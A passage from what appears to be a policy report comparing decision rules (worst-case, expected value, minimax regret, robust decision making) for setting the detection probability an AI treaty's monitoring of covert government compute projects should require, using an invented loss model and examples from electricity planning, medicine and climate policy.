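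−ln(1/*A*) + *A* × (1/*A*) = ln(*A*) + 1

When *A* is below 1, the formula gives a miss probability above 100%, which is impossible, so the best choice is no monitoring.

At the best point, the remaining expected harm is one unit, however high the stakes are. The rest of the loss, ln(*A*), is the cost of monitoring. Stakes a hundred times higher therefore add only ln(100), or about 4.6 units, to the minimum loss.

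Two states of the world are enough to compare the decision rules. *A* is 2 in the low-stakes state, which covers the slow-growth and compute-limited worlds, and 200 in the high-stakes state, which is the software-feedback world. Both values are invented. The best detection probability is 50% in the low-stakes state, with a loss of 1.69, and 99.5% in the high-stakes state, with a loss of 6.30.

| Detection probability | Cost of monitoring | Loss if stakes are low (*A* = 2) | Loss if stakes are high (*A* = 200) |
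|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.69 | 100.69 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 1.89 | 51.39 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.10 | 13.00 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.63 | 6.61 |
| 99.5% | 5.30 | 5.31 | 6.30 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 7.11 |

Monitoring too little when stakes are high is a far worse mistake than monitoring too much when they are low. A government that chose 50% and turned out to face high stakes would lose 16 times as much as it had to, compared with about three times as much for one that chose 99.5% and turned out to face low stakes.

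### Where the formula is too simple

These results depend heavily on the cost curve. Suppose halving the miss probability roughly doubled the cost instead of adding a fixed amount. The curve 1/*m* − 1 behaves this way, and with it the best miss probability is 1/√*A*. The best detection probability then falls from 99.5% to about 93% in the high-stakes state, and from 50% to about 29% in the low-stakes state.

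There is some reason to fear a curve like that. The logarithmic curve would hold if each added layer of monitoring failed independently, but an evader looks for a single trick that defeats several layers. The AI Futures Project's own example of a covert project is a site beneath a hydroelectric power station, which could draw electricity that never passed through the public grid and release its heat into the river. That would weaken both electricity monitoring and infrared satellite imaging.

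A real curve would not be smooth either. Governments would have to pay for research and the first devices before they got any detection, and each new layer would raise the cost in a jump. The miss probability may also have a floor. If no amount of money could bring it below 5%, the smallest loss in the high-stakes state would be 13.00, and a treaty requirement of 99.5% detection would be impossible to meet.

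Measuring every loss in one unit hides disagreements between governments. If one government disliked foreign inspectors enough that each unit of monitoring hurt it twice as much, its stakes would halve to 1 and 100. It would then want no monitoring in the low-stakes state and 99% detection in the high-stakes state. Some people would also refuse to put human extinction on the same scale as money. If they treat extinction as an infinite loss, they would accept no miss probability above zero, and the formula can't give them a workable requirement.

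The stakes in the formula also stay fixed however strict the monitoring is. In reality, stricter monitoring may deter cheating, but it may also keep states that object to inspections from signing. Either effect could substantially change the best requirement.

### The worst-case rule

Loss rises with the stakes, so the high-stakes state is the worst one at every detection probability. A negotiator who follows the worst-case rule sets *A* to 200 and gets a detection probability of 99.5%. The answer is the same whether the negotiator thinks the high-stakes state is 90% likely or one in a million, provided it is among the states considered.

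The rule's main attraction for a treaty is that rival governments would not have to agree on a forecast of AI takeoff, only on which states are possible and how bad each would be. The rule also guarantees that, in this model, a government that chooses 99.5% loses at most 6.30 units.

The philosopher John Rawls thought this kind of caution reasonable under three conditions: people have no good basis for probabilities, they care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could end in something they could not accept. Deep uncertainty about takeoff meets the first condition, and a rival's decisive advantage is plausibly an outcome that no government could accept. The second condition is doubtful. Raising detection from 50% to 99.5% adds 4.6 units of cost, and many governments would care about that difference because it might mean foreign inspectors living permanently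 at their most sensitive sites.

Planning for the worst also makes sense against an opponent. A cheater can pick its method after studying the monitoring, so engineers should design against the best evasion they can think of. Cankaya does this by assuming that all of the cheating government's domestic companies help it. Harack and colleagues also made pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusion would still hold if conditions were easier. But no opponent decides how AI takeoff works, so pessimism about an evader's skill doesn't justify equal pessimism about whether a small project could achieve a software feedback loop.

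Critics of the rule object that it makes people give up a great deal to avoid something very unlikely. The economist John Harsanyi's example was a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Because the plane to Chicago might crash, the worst-case rule has her take the dull job. In a milder case from the detection table, raising the requirement from 99% to 99.5% reduces the loss by 0.31 units in the high-stakes state and increases it by 0.68 in the low-stakes state. The higher requirement is better on average only if the high-stakes state is more than about 69% likely, but a negotiator following the worst-case rule chooses it however unlikely that state is.

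The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of states. If one delegation adds a state in which *A* is 2,000, the required detection probability rises to 99.95% and the guaranteed maximum loss to 8.60. Adding milder states changes neither number. If other delegations object that the new state is too far-fetched to include, they are judging its probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

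### The expected-value rule

Let *p* be the probability that the negotiator gives the high-stakes state. Because the loss rises in a straight line with *A*, she only needs the average stakes to find the smallest average loss:

average *A* = 2 × (1 − *p*) + 200 × *p* = 2 + 198*p*

The best miss probability is 1 divided by this average.

| Probability of the high-stakes state | Average stakes | Best detection probability | Average loss |
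|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.98 | about 75% | 2.38 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 95.4% | 4.08 |
| 50% | 101 | 99.0% | 5.62 |

Even a 1% chance of high stakes raises the best detection probability from 50% to 75%, because the high stakes are so much larger than the low ones. A negotiator who raises her estimate of that chance from 1% to 50% cuts the miss probability she will allow from one in four to one in a hundred, and more than triples the spending on monitoring.

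Informed people's probability estimates differ enough to change the requirement. In the METR survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of a sharp acceleration by 2029 at 8%, and the median expert put it at 20%. A sharp acceleration is not the same as the high-stakes state, but if these were the probabilities of that state, the requirements would be 94.4% and 97.6% respectively, and the superforecaster would accept more than twice as many misses as the expert.

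The best defence of the rule comes from Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that a person can hold about anything, including an event that will happen only once. They argue that a negotiator can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them, because her choice implies one anyway. Turning the formula round gives

*p* = (1/*m* − 2) / 198

Demanding 90% detection implies a probability of about 4% for the high-stakes state, 95% implies about 9%, and 99% implies just under 50%. The worst-case answer of 99.5% implies 100%, so a government that insists on it is acting as if it were certain of high stakes. Bayesians would say that a government without that certainty should choose a different requirement. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this argument a formal basis in 1954 when he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if averaging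 over some set of probabilities.

Stating probabilities also helps because others can then compare them with a government's other claims. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a tiny covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's large projects, which have far more computing power, to get there much sooner, probably in a few months. A government that demands near-perfect detection because it fears tiny projects should therefore be very worried about an open race as well. If it says there is no hurry to make a deal, its negotiating partners can point out the inconsistency.

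However, the implied probabilities depend on the stakes being exactly 2 and 200. A demand for 95% could come from a government that thinks high stakes are 9% likely, or from one that is sure that *A* is 20. An observer can't tell which unless the two sides have already agreed on the stakes and the costs.

Not everyone accepts Savage's conditions, either. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 counterexample has two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. Bayesians call this preference a mistake, while others see it as a reasonable dislike of unknown odds. A government that won't name one probability for a fast takeoff might defend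 its position the same way.

The larger difficulty for a treaty is that two governments must agree on one requirement, and each has a reason to misstate how likely it thinks a fast takeoff is. A government that wants fewer inspectors can claim to expect a slow takeoff, and nobody can prove it is lying.

Averaging doesn't settle the disagreement, because the governments would also have to agree on what to average. Suppose one government assigns the high-stakes state a probability of 1% and the other assigns it 10%. If they average their probabilities, they get 5.5% and a detection requirement of about 92%. If they average their preferred requirements, they get about 85%, which allows nearly twice the probability of a miss. The government that wants less monitoring would therefore propose averaging the requirements, and the other would propose averaging the probabilities.

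## Minimax regret

Two governments that cannot agree on the probability of a fast takeoff can still ask how much worse each detection requirement might turn out to be than the best one. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the requirement whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

The idea began as a criticism of the worst-case rule. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed that rule, defended it in 1950 as reasonable for someone with no probabilities to start from. Leonard Savage, whose later theorem supports the expected-value rule, reviewed Wald's book the following year and called the rule "ultrapessimistic", complaining that a person who followed it might ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that this happens with medical trials. However well a new treatment does in a trial, the result might have been luck,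 so a doctor who looks only at the worst case acts as if the trial had never taken place. Savage instead proposed subtracting from each loss the part that nobody could have avoided, then looking for the worst case in what was left.

### Calculating regret

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each state, find the requirement with the smallest loss.
2. Subtract that smallest loss from the loss of every requirement in the same state. The result is each requirement's regret in that state.
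3. For each requirement, note the largest regret over all the states.
4. Choose the requirement for which this largest regret is smallest.

The detection model again uses invented stakes. Its smallest possible loss is 1.69 units when stakes are low (*A* = 2) and 6.30 when they are high (*A* = 200). A 95% requirement has a loss of 13.00 in the high-stakes state, so its regret there is 6.70. The table gives the regrets for the other requirements, calculated from unrounded losses.

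| Detection probability | Regret if stakes are low | Regret if stakes are high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.39 | 94.39 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 45.09 | 45.09 |
| 95% | 1.40 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 97.7% | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 2.93 | 0.31 | 2.93 |
| 99.5% | 3.62 | 0 | 3.62 |
| 99.9% | 5.22 | 0.81 | 5.22 |

A formula gives the answer without trial and error. The loss is −ln(*m*) + *A* × *m*, and the smallest possible loss is ln(*A*) + 1. Subtracting one from the other, and writing *x* for *A* × *m*, gives

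regret = *x* − 1 − ln(*x*)

Because the best miss probability is 1/*A*, *x* is the ratio of the miss probability a requirement allows to the best one. The regret is zero when *x* is 1. Allowing ten times the best miss probability gives a regret of 6.70, and allowing a tenth of it gives 1.40. A requirement that is ten times too lax therefore causes nearly five times as much regret as one that is ten times too strict.

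As a negotiator tightens the requirement from 50% towards 99.5%, regret rises in the low-stakes state and falls in the high-stakes state. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

2*m* − 1 − ln(2*m*) = 200*m* − 1 − ln(200*m*)

Collecting terms leaves 198*m* = ln(100), so *m* is about 2.3% and the detection requirement is 97.7%. For any two states whose stakes are at least 1, the same steps give

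*m* = ln(*A*_high / *A*_low) / (*A*_high − *A*_low)

### Comparison with the other rules

With a 97.7% requirement, a government is never more than 2.11 units from the best it could have done. The worst-case rule gives a requirement of 99.5%, which has a regret of 3.62 if stakes are low. A negotiator who minimises average loss, assuming a 10% probability of high stakes, chooses 95.4%, which has a regret of 5.96 if stakes are high.

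A government that uses minimax regret still loses something when its forecast is right. If the chance of high stakes really is 10%, the 95.4% requirement has an average regret of 1.93, and choosing 97.7% instead would lose about 0.19 units more on average. Under the same forecast, the worst-case answer would lose 1.33 units more. Whether the extra loss of 0.19 units is acceptable depends on how much the government trusts its 10% forecast.

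Minimax regret also tends to give less extreme answers than the worst-case rule outside this model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, describes worst-case decisions as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compared the two rules on problems with three options, two equally likely states, and each cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329, about 4% lower, under minimax regret.

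The Bayesian argument that every choice implies a probability applies here as well. A 97.7% requirement is the one that an expected-value negotiator would choose if she gave the high-stakes state a probability of 20.7%. In this model, the implied probability depends only on the ratio of the high stakes to the low ones, *R*:

*p* = 1/ln(*R*) − 1/(*R* − 1)

The 20.7% figure follows from the stakes and the costs alone, so it isn't based on anyone's forecast about AI. A Bayesian will object to that, but it may be an advantage for two rival governments, because neither has to accept the other's forecast.

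### When governments can give a range

A government can often rule out some probabilities even when it cannot settle on one. Under a hybrid rule that Manski describes, the government calculates each option's average regret at every probability it has not ruled out, then chooses the option whose highest average is lowest.

Suppose one government puts the chance of high stakes at 1%, the other puts it at 10%, and they treat everything in between as possible. For requirements looser than 97.7%, regret is greater in the high-stakes state, so average regret is largest at a probability of 10%. The hybrid rule therefore gives the requirement that suits that probability, which is 95.4%. If both estimates were above 20.7%, the rule would use the lower one. If they lay on either side of 20.7%, the requirement would be 97.7%. In every case, the rule uses the median of 20.7% and the two governments'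 estimates.

When the parties use the middle number, a government cannot gain by misstating its forecast, whereas it could if they averaged their probabilities or their preferred requirements. The government that forecasts 1% cannot loosen the requirement by claiming 0.1%, because the middle number stays at 10%. The government that forecasts 10% could tighten the requirement by claiming more, but it would then face stricter monitoring than it wants.

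This only works if both governments already accept the stakes of 2 and 200 and the cost of monitoring. A government that wanted fewer inspectors could argue for lower stakes instead of a lower probability. Estimates of harm might be somewhat easier to check than forecasts of takeoff, since they partly concern known things such as military vulnerabilities, but most of the disagreement about AI would remain.

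### Dependence on the highest stakes

Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret gives a lot of influence to whoever adds the most extreme state to the list. The table holds the low stakes at 2 and varies the high stakes.

| High stakes (*A*) | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Probability of high stakes implied by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 87.2% | 32.3% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 20.7% |
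| 2,000 | 99.95% | 99.65% | 14.4% |

When the high stakes rise from 200 to 2,000, a negotiator following the worst-case rule allows a tenth as many misses, and one following minimax regret allows about a seventh as many. The two rules differ less than the name "ultrapessimistic" might suggest. The probability of the high-stakes state implied by minimax regret falls as the stakes rise, but very slowly. Even if a delegation added a state with a million times the low stakes, a government following minimax regret would act as if that state had a 7% chance of being true.

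The mildest state also affects the minimax regret requirement, though it has no effect under the worst-case rule. If a delegation replaces the low stakes of 2 with 1, the point at which monitoring is just not worth buying, the requirement falls slightly, from 97.7% to 97.3%. Governments would therefore have reason to argue about the lowest and highest stakes on the list, but not about those in between. Including a state with stakes of 20 leaves the requirement at 97.7%, even if every expert thinks that state is the most likely one.

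Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If a planner is choosing a single number, such as a detection probability, and costs meet a mild mathematical condition, two states determine the minimax regret answer. Their main example comes from Great Britain, where the electricity system operator advises each year on how much generating capacity the country should pay for. Cost rises in proportion to capacity, and the expected shortage falls roughly exponentially as capacity grows. The detection model uses the same formula, with monitors in place of power stations and missed projects in place of blackouts.

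For the winter of 2019–20, the operator assumed that new capacity cost £49,000 per megawatt and that each megawatt-hour of unmet demand did £17,000 of harm. Minimax regret, applied to 19 scenarios (five major and 14 minor), gave a recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios, both minor, determined that figure. Changing the other 17 would not have affected it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. The operator kept using the rule, but in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts raised concerns about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities in this way largely replace them with an arbitrary choice of scenarios.

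They suggest a compromise in which planners group the scenarios around a few core ones and agree that each extreme version is no more likely than its core. For takeoff models, governments might agree that a software feedback loop needing very few chips is no more likely than one needing a moderate number. Regret from the extreme version would then get at most half the weight in that group's average. The governments would still have to agree on some comparisons of likelihood, but not on specific probabilities.

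Decision theory does not settle which states belong on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that general reasoning ability matters most in choosing a realistic list, because the same rule can lead to very different actions from different lists. They warn against assuming a single state on weak evidence, which they call "incredible certitude", and against admitting so many states that credible information stops counting, which they call nihilism. A delegation that allows for only one takeoff model makes the first mistake, while one that insists on stakes of 2,000 because nobody can disprove them may be making the second.

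In their paper on missing data, they recommend starting from the weakest assumptions and strengthening them step by step to see how much each one changes the conclusion. The table above does this in a small way. If negotiators accept that stakes cannot exceed 200, the requirement falls from 99.65% to 97.7%, which allows nearly seven times as many misses. They can then judge whether the evidence for that limit is strong enough to justify the lower requirement.

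The assumed cost of monitoring matters as much as the choice between rules. On the steeper cost curve, 1/*m* − 1, minimax regret would give 87.1% instead of 97.7%.

### Chernoff's objection

Suppose negotiators must choose between two drafts, one requiring 97.7% detection and the other 99%. The 99% draft is worse by 0.82 units if stakes are low, and the 97.7% draft is worse by 1.81 units if they are high. The 99% draft's largest regret is smaller, so a negotiator using minimax regret picks it. But if the talks were open to every possible requirement, the same negotiator would pick 97.7%.

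The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a condition now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Manski, Chernoff considered the objection very serious but did not explain why a reasonable rule must meet the condition. Some later theorists, including Ken Binmore, have agreed with Chernoff.

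A limit on what monitors can achieve has a similar effect. Suppose that no system can exceed 98% detection. The smallest achievable loss in the high-stakes state then rises from 6.30 to 7.91, so the regret of every looser requirement in that state falls by 1.61. The regrets in the two states are now equal at 96.9%, which replaces 97.7% as the minimax-regret requirement. Compared with 97.7%, this adds 1.33 units to the loss if stakes are high and reduces it by 0.28 if they are low. The negotiator accepts looser monitoring after learning that detection above 98% is impossible, even though 97.7% is still achievable.

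Minimax regret could cause practical trouble in negotiations, where delegations often compare proposals in pairs. Anderson and Zachary show that with three or more states of the world, comparing options in pairs by regret can lead in a circle, with each option losing to another. Governments also tend to give their delegations a ranked list of acceptable outcomes. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no fixed ranking can represent the choices of players who minimise regret, because those choices depend on the whole set of options.

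Delegations could also exploit this effect. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some state, someone can always design another option whose addition makes the first the minimax regret choice. In an invented example, a delegation that wants 99.5% detection proposes closing all large data centres. It claims that closure would cause a loss of only 2 units in the high-stakes state, counting the other dangers it would remove, and 20 units in the low-stakes state. Nobody following the rule would choose closure, since its largest regret is over 18. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the high-stakes state from 6.30 to 2, which raises the regret of every other option there by 4.30. The minimax regret choice then moves from 97.7% to 99.5%.

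### What other rules give up

Chernoff's condition looks less decisive beside the alternatives. John Milnor, then a young mathematician, had studied in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND paper of 1951, what one could reasonably ask of a rule for choosing without probabilities. Suppose that a rule can compare any two options, that it favours an option that does better in every state, and that it treats states alike regardless of their names. Milnor's results imply that no such rule can also have all of the following properties:

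- An extra cost that falls equally on every option in one state makes no difference to the choice.
- Listing the same state twice makes no difference.
- Adding or removing an option makes no difference to the order of the others.

In the detection model, each rule lacks one of them. The table includes a simple form of the expected-value rule that gives every listed state the same probability. The ten extra units of cost might represent a financial crash that would follow if AI proved disappointing and would do the same damage under any requirement.

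| Change to the problem | Worst-case rule | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Ten units of cost added to every option in the low-stakes state | 94.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| High-stakes state listed twice | 99.5% | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Nothing above 98% achievable | 98% | 98% | 96.9% |

In the last row, negotiators using the other two rules switch to 98% only because their first choice is no longer available, while a negotiator using minimax regret switches away from an option that is still available.

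For a treaty on AI, ignoring unavoidable losses seems at least as important as ignoring unavailable options. Takeoff would affect employment, growth and military power regardless of monitoring, and governments could argue for years about the size of those effects. Minimax regret makes that argument unnecessary because the effects cancel when negotiators subtract to find regret. Under the worst-case rule, a disputed estimate of a financial crash could change the detection requirement from 99.5% to 94.9%. Minimax regret also prevents delegations from gaining influence by splitting their favourite takeoff model into several near-identical versions, a tactic that would work if every model were given equal probability.

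A Bayesian can have all three properties by dropping the condition that every state counts alike and giving the states unequal probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result: any regret-based rule that changes smoothly with the costs and meets Chernoff's condition is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. A government that uses such a rule is therefore in effect assigning probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead treats violations of Chernoff's condition as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, the economists' term for deep uncertainty.

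According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye also found eight axioms that single out minimax regret. He replaces Chernoff's condition with a weaker one. If there is no state in which a new option is better than all the existing ones, adding it cannot change the choice, except by being chosen itself. Chernoff's original condition still holds in full when there is no uncertainty, meaning that each option has the same outcome in every state.

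The weaker condition rules out some kinds of manipulation. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that it prevents the decoy effect, in which someone adds a plainly inferior option to make a similar one look attractive. A delegation could not win support for a 95% requirement by also proposing a worse version of it. In the two-state detection model, only 50% and 99.5% are best in some state, so the parties can add or remove any other requirement without changing the 97.7% answer. The closure proposal worked because the delegation claimed that it was best in the high-stakes state. Arguments about which options are possible would therefore focus on whether monitors can reach 99.5% and whether any other option would do better in the worst case.

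The axioms also favour minimax regret in one respect. Suppose that, whichever requirement the negotiators choose, there is an even chance that the talks collapse and some fixed fallback takes effect. Because this chance is the same for every option, it arguably should not affect which one they prefer. Under minimax regret it doesn't, because it halves every regret, so their ranking stays the same. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that worst-case reasoning, even with a set of probabilities, meets this test only for fallbacks that have the same outcome in every state.

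In 1993 Amartya Sen questioned whether formal consistency is a good test of a rule. There can be good reasons for the right choice to depend on the set of options, as when a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. Manski defends minimax regret on more practical grounds, arguing that a violation of Chernoff's condition matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret has a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The fall from 97.7% to 96.9% passes this test because the looser requirement is cheaper if stakes are low.

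Manski's defence is persuasive for a single decision-maker who knows which options exist, but it is weaker for a treaty, because the rival governments themselves would say what is achievable. They could reduce the problem by having a joint technical body fix the list of feasible requirements before anybody calculates regrets. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option in each state instead of the best. A single extreme proposal then has much less effect, although the median would depend on how many similar requirements the parties put on the list.

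### Medical treatment

Manski has applied minimax regret mainly to choices between treatments when the evidence is incomplete. In one set of calculations, a planner has records of patients who each received either treatment A or treatment B, and must choose one treatment for everybody. The records show whether each patient recovered, but not whether the patient would have recovered under the other treatment. Each possible set of these missing outcomes is a state of the world.

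The obvious method is to choose the treatment with the higher recovery rate. Manski calculated that if 90% of the patients had received B, the largest regret of this method would be 0.9, meaning the planner might forgo 90 recoveries in every 100 patients. For example, if nearly everyone recovered on both treatments, with A very slightly ahead, the planner would switch everybody to A with no evidence from the records that the 90% who did well on B would also do well on A.

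A method designed with regret in mind counts each patient who recovered on B, or failed to recover on A, as a point for B. The planner chooses B if more than half of the patients count in its favour. Manski estimated the method's largest regret by simulating 5,000 samples for each state. It was between 0.34 and 0.40 for samples of 25 to 100 patients, whatever share had received each treatment. The largest regret rose with sample size and would approach 0.5, because additional records have the same gap.

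Manski added the assumption that, for each treatment, the recovery rate of the patients who received it and the rate the others would have had with it differ by at most 50 percentage points. With 100 patients, 90% of them on B, this halved the obvious method's largest regret to 0.45, while the other method's fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. But in a trial that randomly assigns similar numbers of patients to each treatment, the obvious method comes close to minimising the largest regret.

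Records of treaty compliance have a similar gap because they leave out the violations that monitors missed. More years of the same records would not fill it, so a decade with no detected violations of an AI treaty would not by itself justify a much looser detection requirement.

### Climate policy

The closest parallel to disagreement about AI takeoff is economists' disagreement about climate change. Their integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy, give different estimates of the damage warming would do. In 2012 the economist Iverson applied minimax regret to one such model, the 2007 version of William Nordhaus's DICE. He used three possible values for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and three for the damage that warming would do. As Cai notes, Iverson also varied the weight that policymakers put on the environment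 and on economic growth.

In a much larger study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of damage. For each model they worked out the best path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300. They tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and calculated the regret in each of the 10,000 cases.

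The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer, and 30% reach net zero only after 2100. On the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all the paths, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. Rennels and colleagues found that the path that is best on average, if every model is equally likely, reaches net zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret path.

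The reason is that emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. When a path emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much for the model in which the researchers tested it, the average regret was about four times as high, and the largest regret about 15 times as high, as when it emitted the same amount too little. Models in which warming permanently slows economic growth produced the highest regrets, particularly in combination with high projected emissions. Economists dispute whether warming has this effect, so the result depends heavily on one contested assumption about damage, as the detection model's result depends on the software-feedback state.

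The conclusion does not depend entirely on the worst case. When Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret over the 100 paths instead of the largest regret, the chosen path was nearly the same until 2050 and reached zero emissions in the same year. It differed afterwards, removing carbon dioxide from the air several decades later.

Their procedure may have pushed the answer towards the strict end, because it considered only paths that were best for at least one model. Applied to the detection model, that restriction would leave only 50% and 99.5% as options. Since 99.5% has a much smaller maximum regret, minimax regret would select it, the worst-case answer, instead of 97.7%. With 100 candidate paths, the distortion is probably much smaller.

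Minimax regret can be laxer than averaging. In the detection model, minimax regret gives a requirement of 97.7%, while averaging over the two states with equal probability gives 99.0%. If only one in ten states had high stakes, averaging with equal probabilities would give 95.4%. Averaging was also laxer in the climate study, probably because the models with very high damage were a minority of the 100, so the milder ones pulled the average down. A negotiator who expects minimax regret to produce a strict requirement should check how many of the states being averaged are extreme.

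Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they left out several things, including climate tipping points and most of the uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions. Their paths also stay fixed even as new information arrives. This simplification would matter more for AI, because governments could learn within a few years whether a software feedback loop was under way, and a treaty could provide for stricter monitoring if it was.

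A government might adopt a plan that minimises its largest regret over everything it could learn, then find, once some evidence arrives, that recalculating favours a different requirement. Its treaty partners would therefore have reason to doubt that it would keep to the plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out axioms for a form of minimax regret that avoids this conflict. It keeps Stoye's weaker condition on irrelevant options and adds conditions on how choices made before the evidence arrives relate to those made afterwards.

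## Robust decision making

Minimax regret gives a single requirement, 97.7%, and two extreme states determine it. Negotiators could instead use robust decision making (RDM) to find requirements that would do tolerably well across the whole range of states. Analysts at RAND developed RDM around 2000 for policies whose results take decades to appear.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of "What will the long-term future bring?" Policy analysts more often make a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, parties who take this approach either cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or agree on a forecast and adopt a plan that fails when the forecast turns out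 wrong.

According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), RDM grew out of two older planning techniques. In one, planners write a few stories about the future and prepare for each. In the other, they look for the assumptions that would wreck their plan if they proved false. RAND's analysts added computer simulation so that they could test a plan against thousands of futures instead of two or three. Each future is one combination of values for everything uncertain, which this report has so far called a state of the world.

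The procedure has five steps:

1. List the uncertain facts, the options, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
2. Run every option through the model in many different futures.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails.
4. Use what the failures reveal to design better options, and run the model again.
5. Show the decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim of robust decision making as better decisions, not better predictions. The parties take part throughout so they can learn from the results and perhaps move towards agreement.

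### Which requirements are good enough

The main uncertainty in setting a detection requirement is the stakes, *A*, which range from 2 to 200 in the invented model. The options are detection probabilities, and the loss formula gives the loss for each combination of stakes and detection probability. Suppose the negotiators measure success by regret and call a requirement acceptable if its regret is at most 3 units, whatever the stakes turn out to be.

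Regret is *x* − 1 − ln(*x*), where *x* is the stakes *A* times the miss probability *m*. A requirement passes if its regret is at most 3, which means *x* must be between about 0.0187 and 5.75. At stakes of 200, a requirement therefore passes only if it allows a miss probability of at most 2.9%. At stakes of 2, it passes only if it allows at least 0.9%, because anything stricter costs too much for the harm it prevents. Detection probabilities between 97.1% and 99.1% pass at all stakes from 2 to 200.

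| Largest regret the parties will tolerate | Requirements that pass at all stakes from 2 to 200 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96.5% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 97.1% to 99.1% |
| 2.5 | 97.4% to 98.4% |
| Below 2.11 | None |

A band leaves negotiators room to bargain. The strict end of the 3-unit band costs 1.1 units more than the lax end, or about $11 billion at the invented price of $10 billion a unit. One government might accept the strict end in return for something it wants elsewhere in the treaty. The band also suits governments with different forecasts. A negotiator who minimises her average loss will choose a requirement inside it if she puts the probability of high stakes between 17% and 53%. If she puts it at 8%, she will choose a requirement of 94.4%, which falls outside the band because its regret at high stakes is 7.8 units.

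### Finding where a requirement fails

Suppose one delegation proposes a 95% detection requirement because 95% is a round number and the IAEA uses a similar figure. The cost of monitoring is uncertain too, so the analysts test the proposal with a cost *c* of half a unit, one unit and two units for each 2.7-fold cut in the miss probability *m*. The loss becomes −*c* × ln(*m*) + *A* × *m*.

| Cost of monitoring | Stakes at which 95% detection has a regret above 3 |
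|---|---|
| Half a unit | Above about 92 |
| One unit | Above about 115 |
| Two units | Above about 154, and below about 3.6 |

The 95% requirement fails at high stakes because too many projects go undetected. When monitoring is cheap, it fails at lower stakes too, since the parties could easily have afforded a stricter requirement. When monitoring costs double, it also fails at the lowest stakes, because the parties have bought more detection than the danger justified.

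Failures are easy to read off a table when a model has two uncertain facts, but real models have dozens, and their failures can be hard to describe. RAND's analysts use a technique called scenario discovery, in which a computer searches for a simple description that covers most of the failures and few other futures. One common algorithm starts with a box containing every future and repeatedly trims a thin slice off its edges, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures.

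Analysts judge the resulting box mainly by its coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. A box around every future has full coverage but doesn't show which conditions lead to failure, while a tiny box may have perfect density but leave out most failures. Analysts also want a box with few conditions, so that a minister can understand it.

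For example, pairing 100 values of the stakes (2, 4, 6 and so on up to 200) with each of the three costs gives 300 futures. The 95% requirement fails in 122 of them.

| Description of the failures | Futures it includes | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of 94 or more | 162 | 99% | 75% |
| Stakes of 116 or more | 129 | 90% | 85% |
| Stakes of 116 or more, and cost of one unit or less | 86 | 70% | 100% |
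| Stakes of 154 or more | 72 | 59% | 100% |

A negotiator could reasonably use the second description, "95% fails if stakes are above about 115". It is right 85% of the time, misses a tenth of the failures, and omits the cost of monitoring.

### Which evidence about takeoff matters

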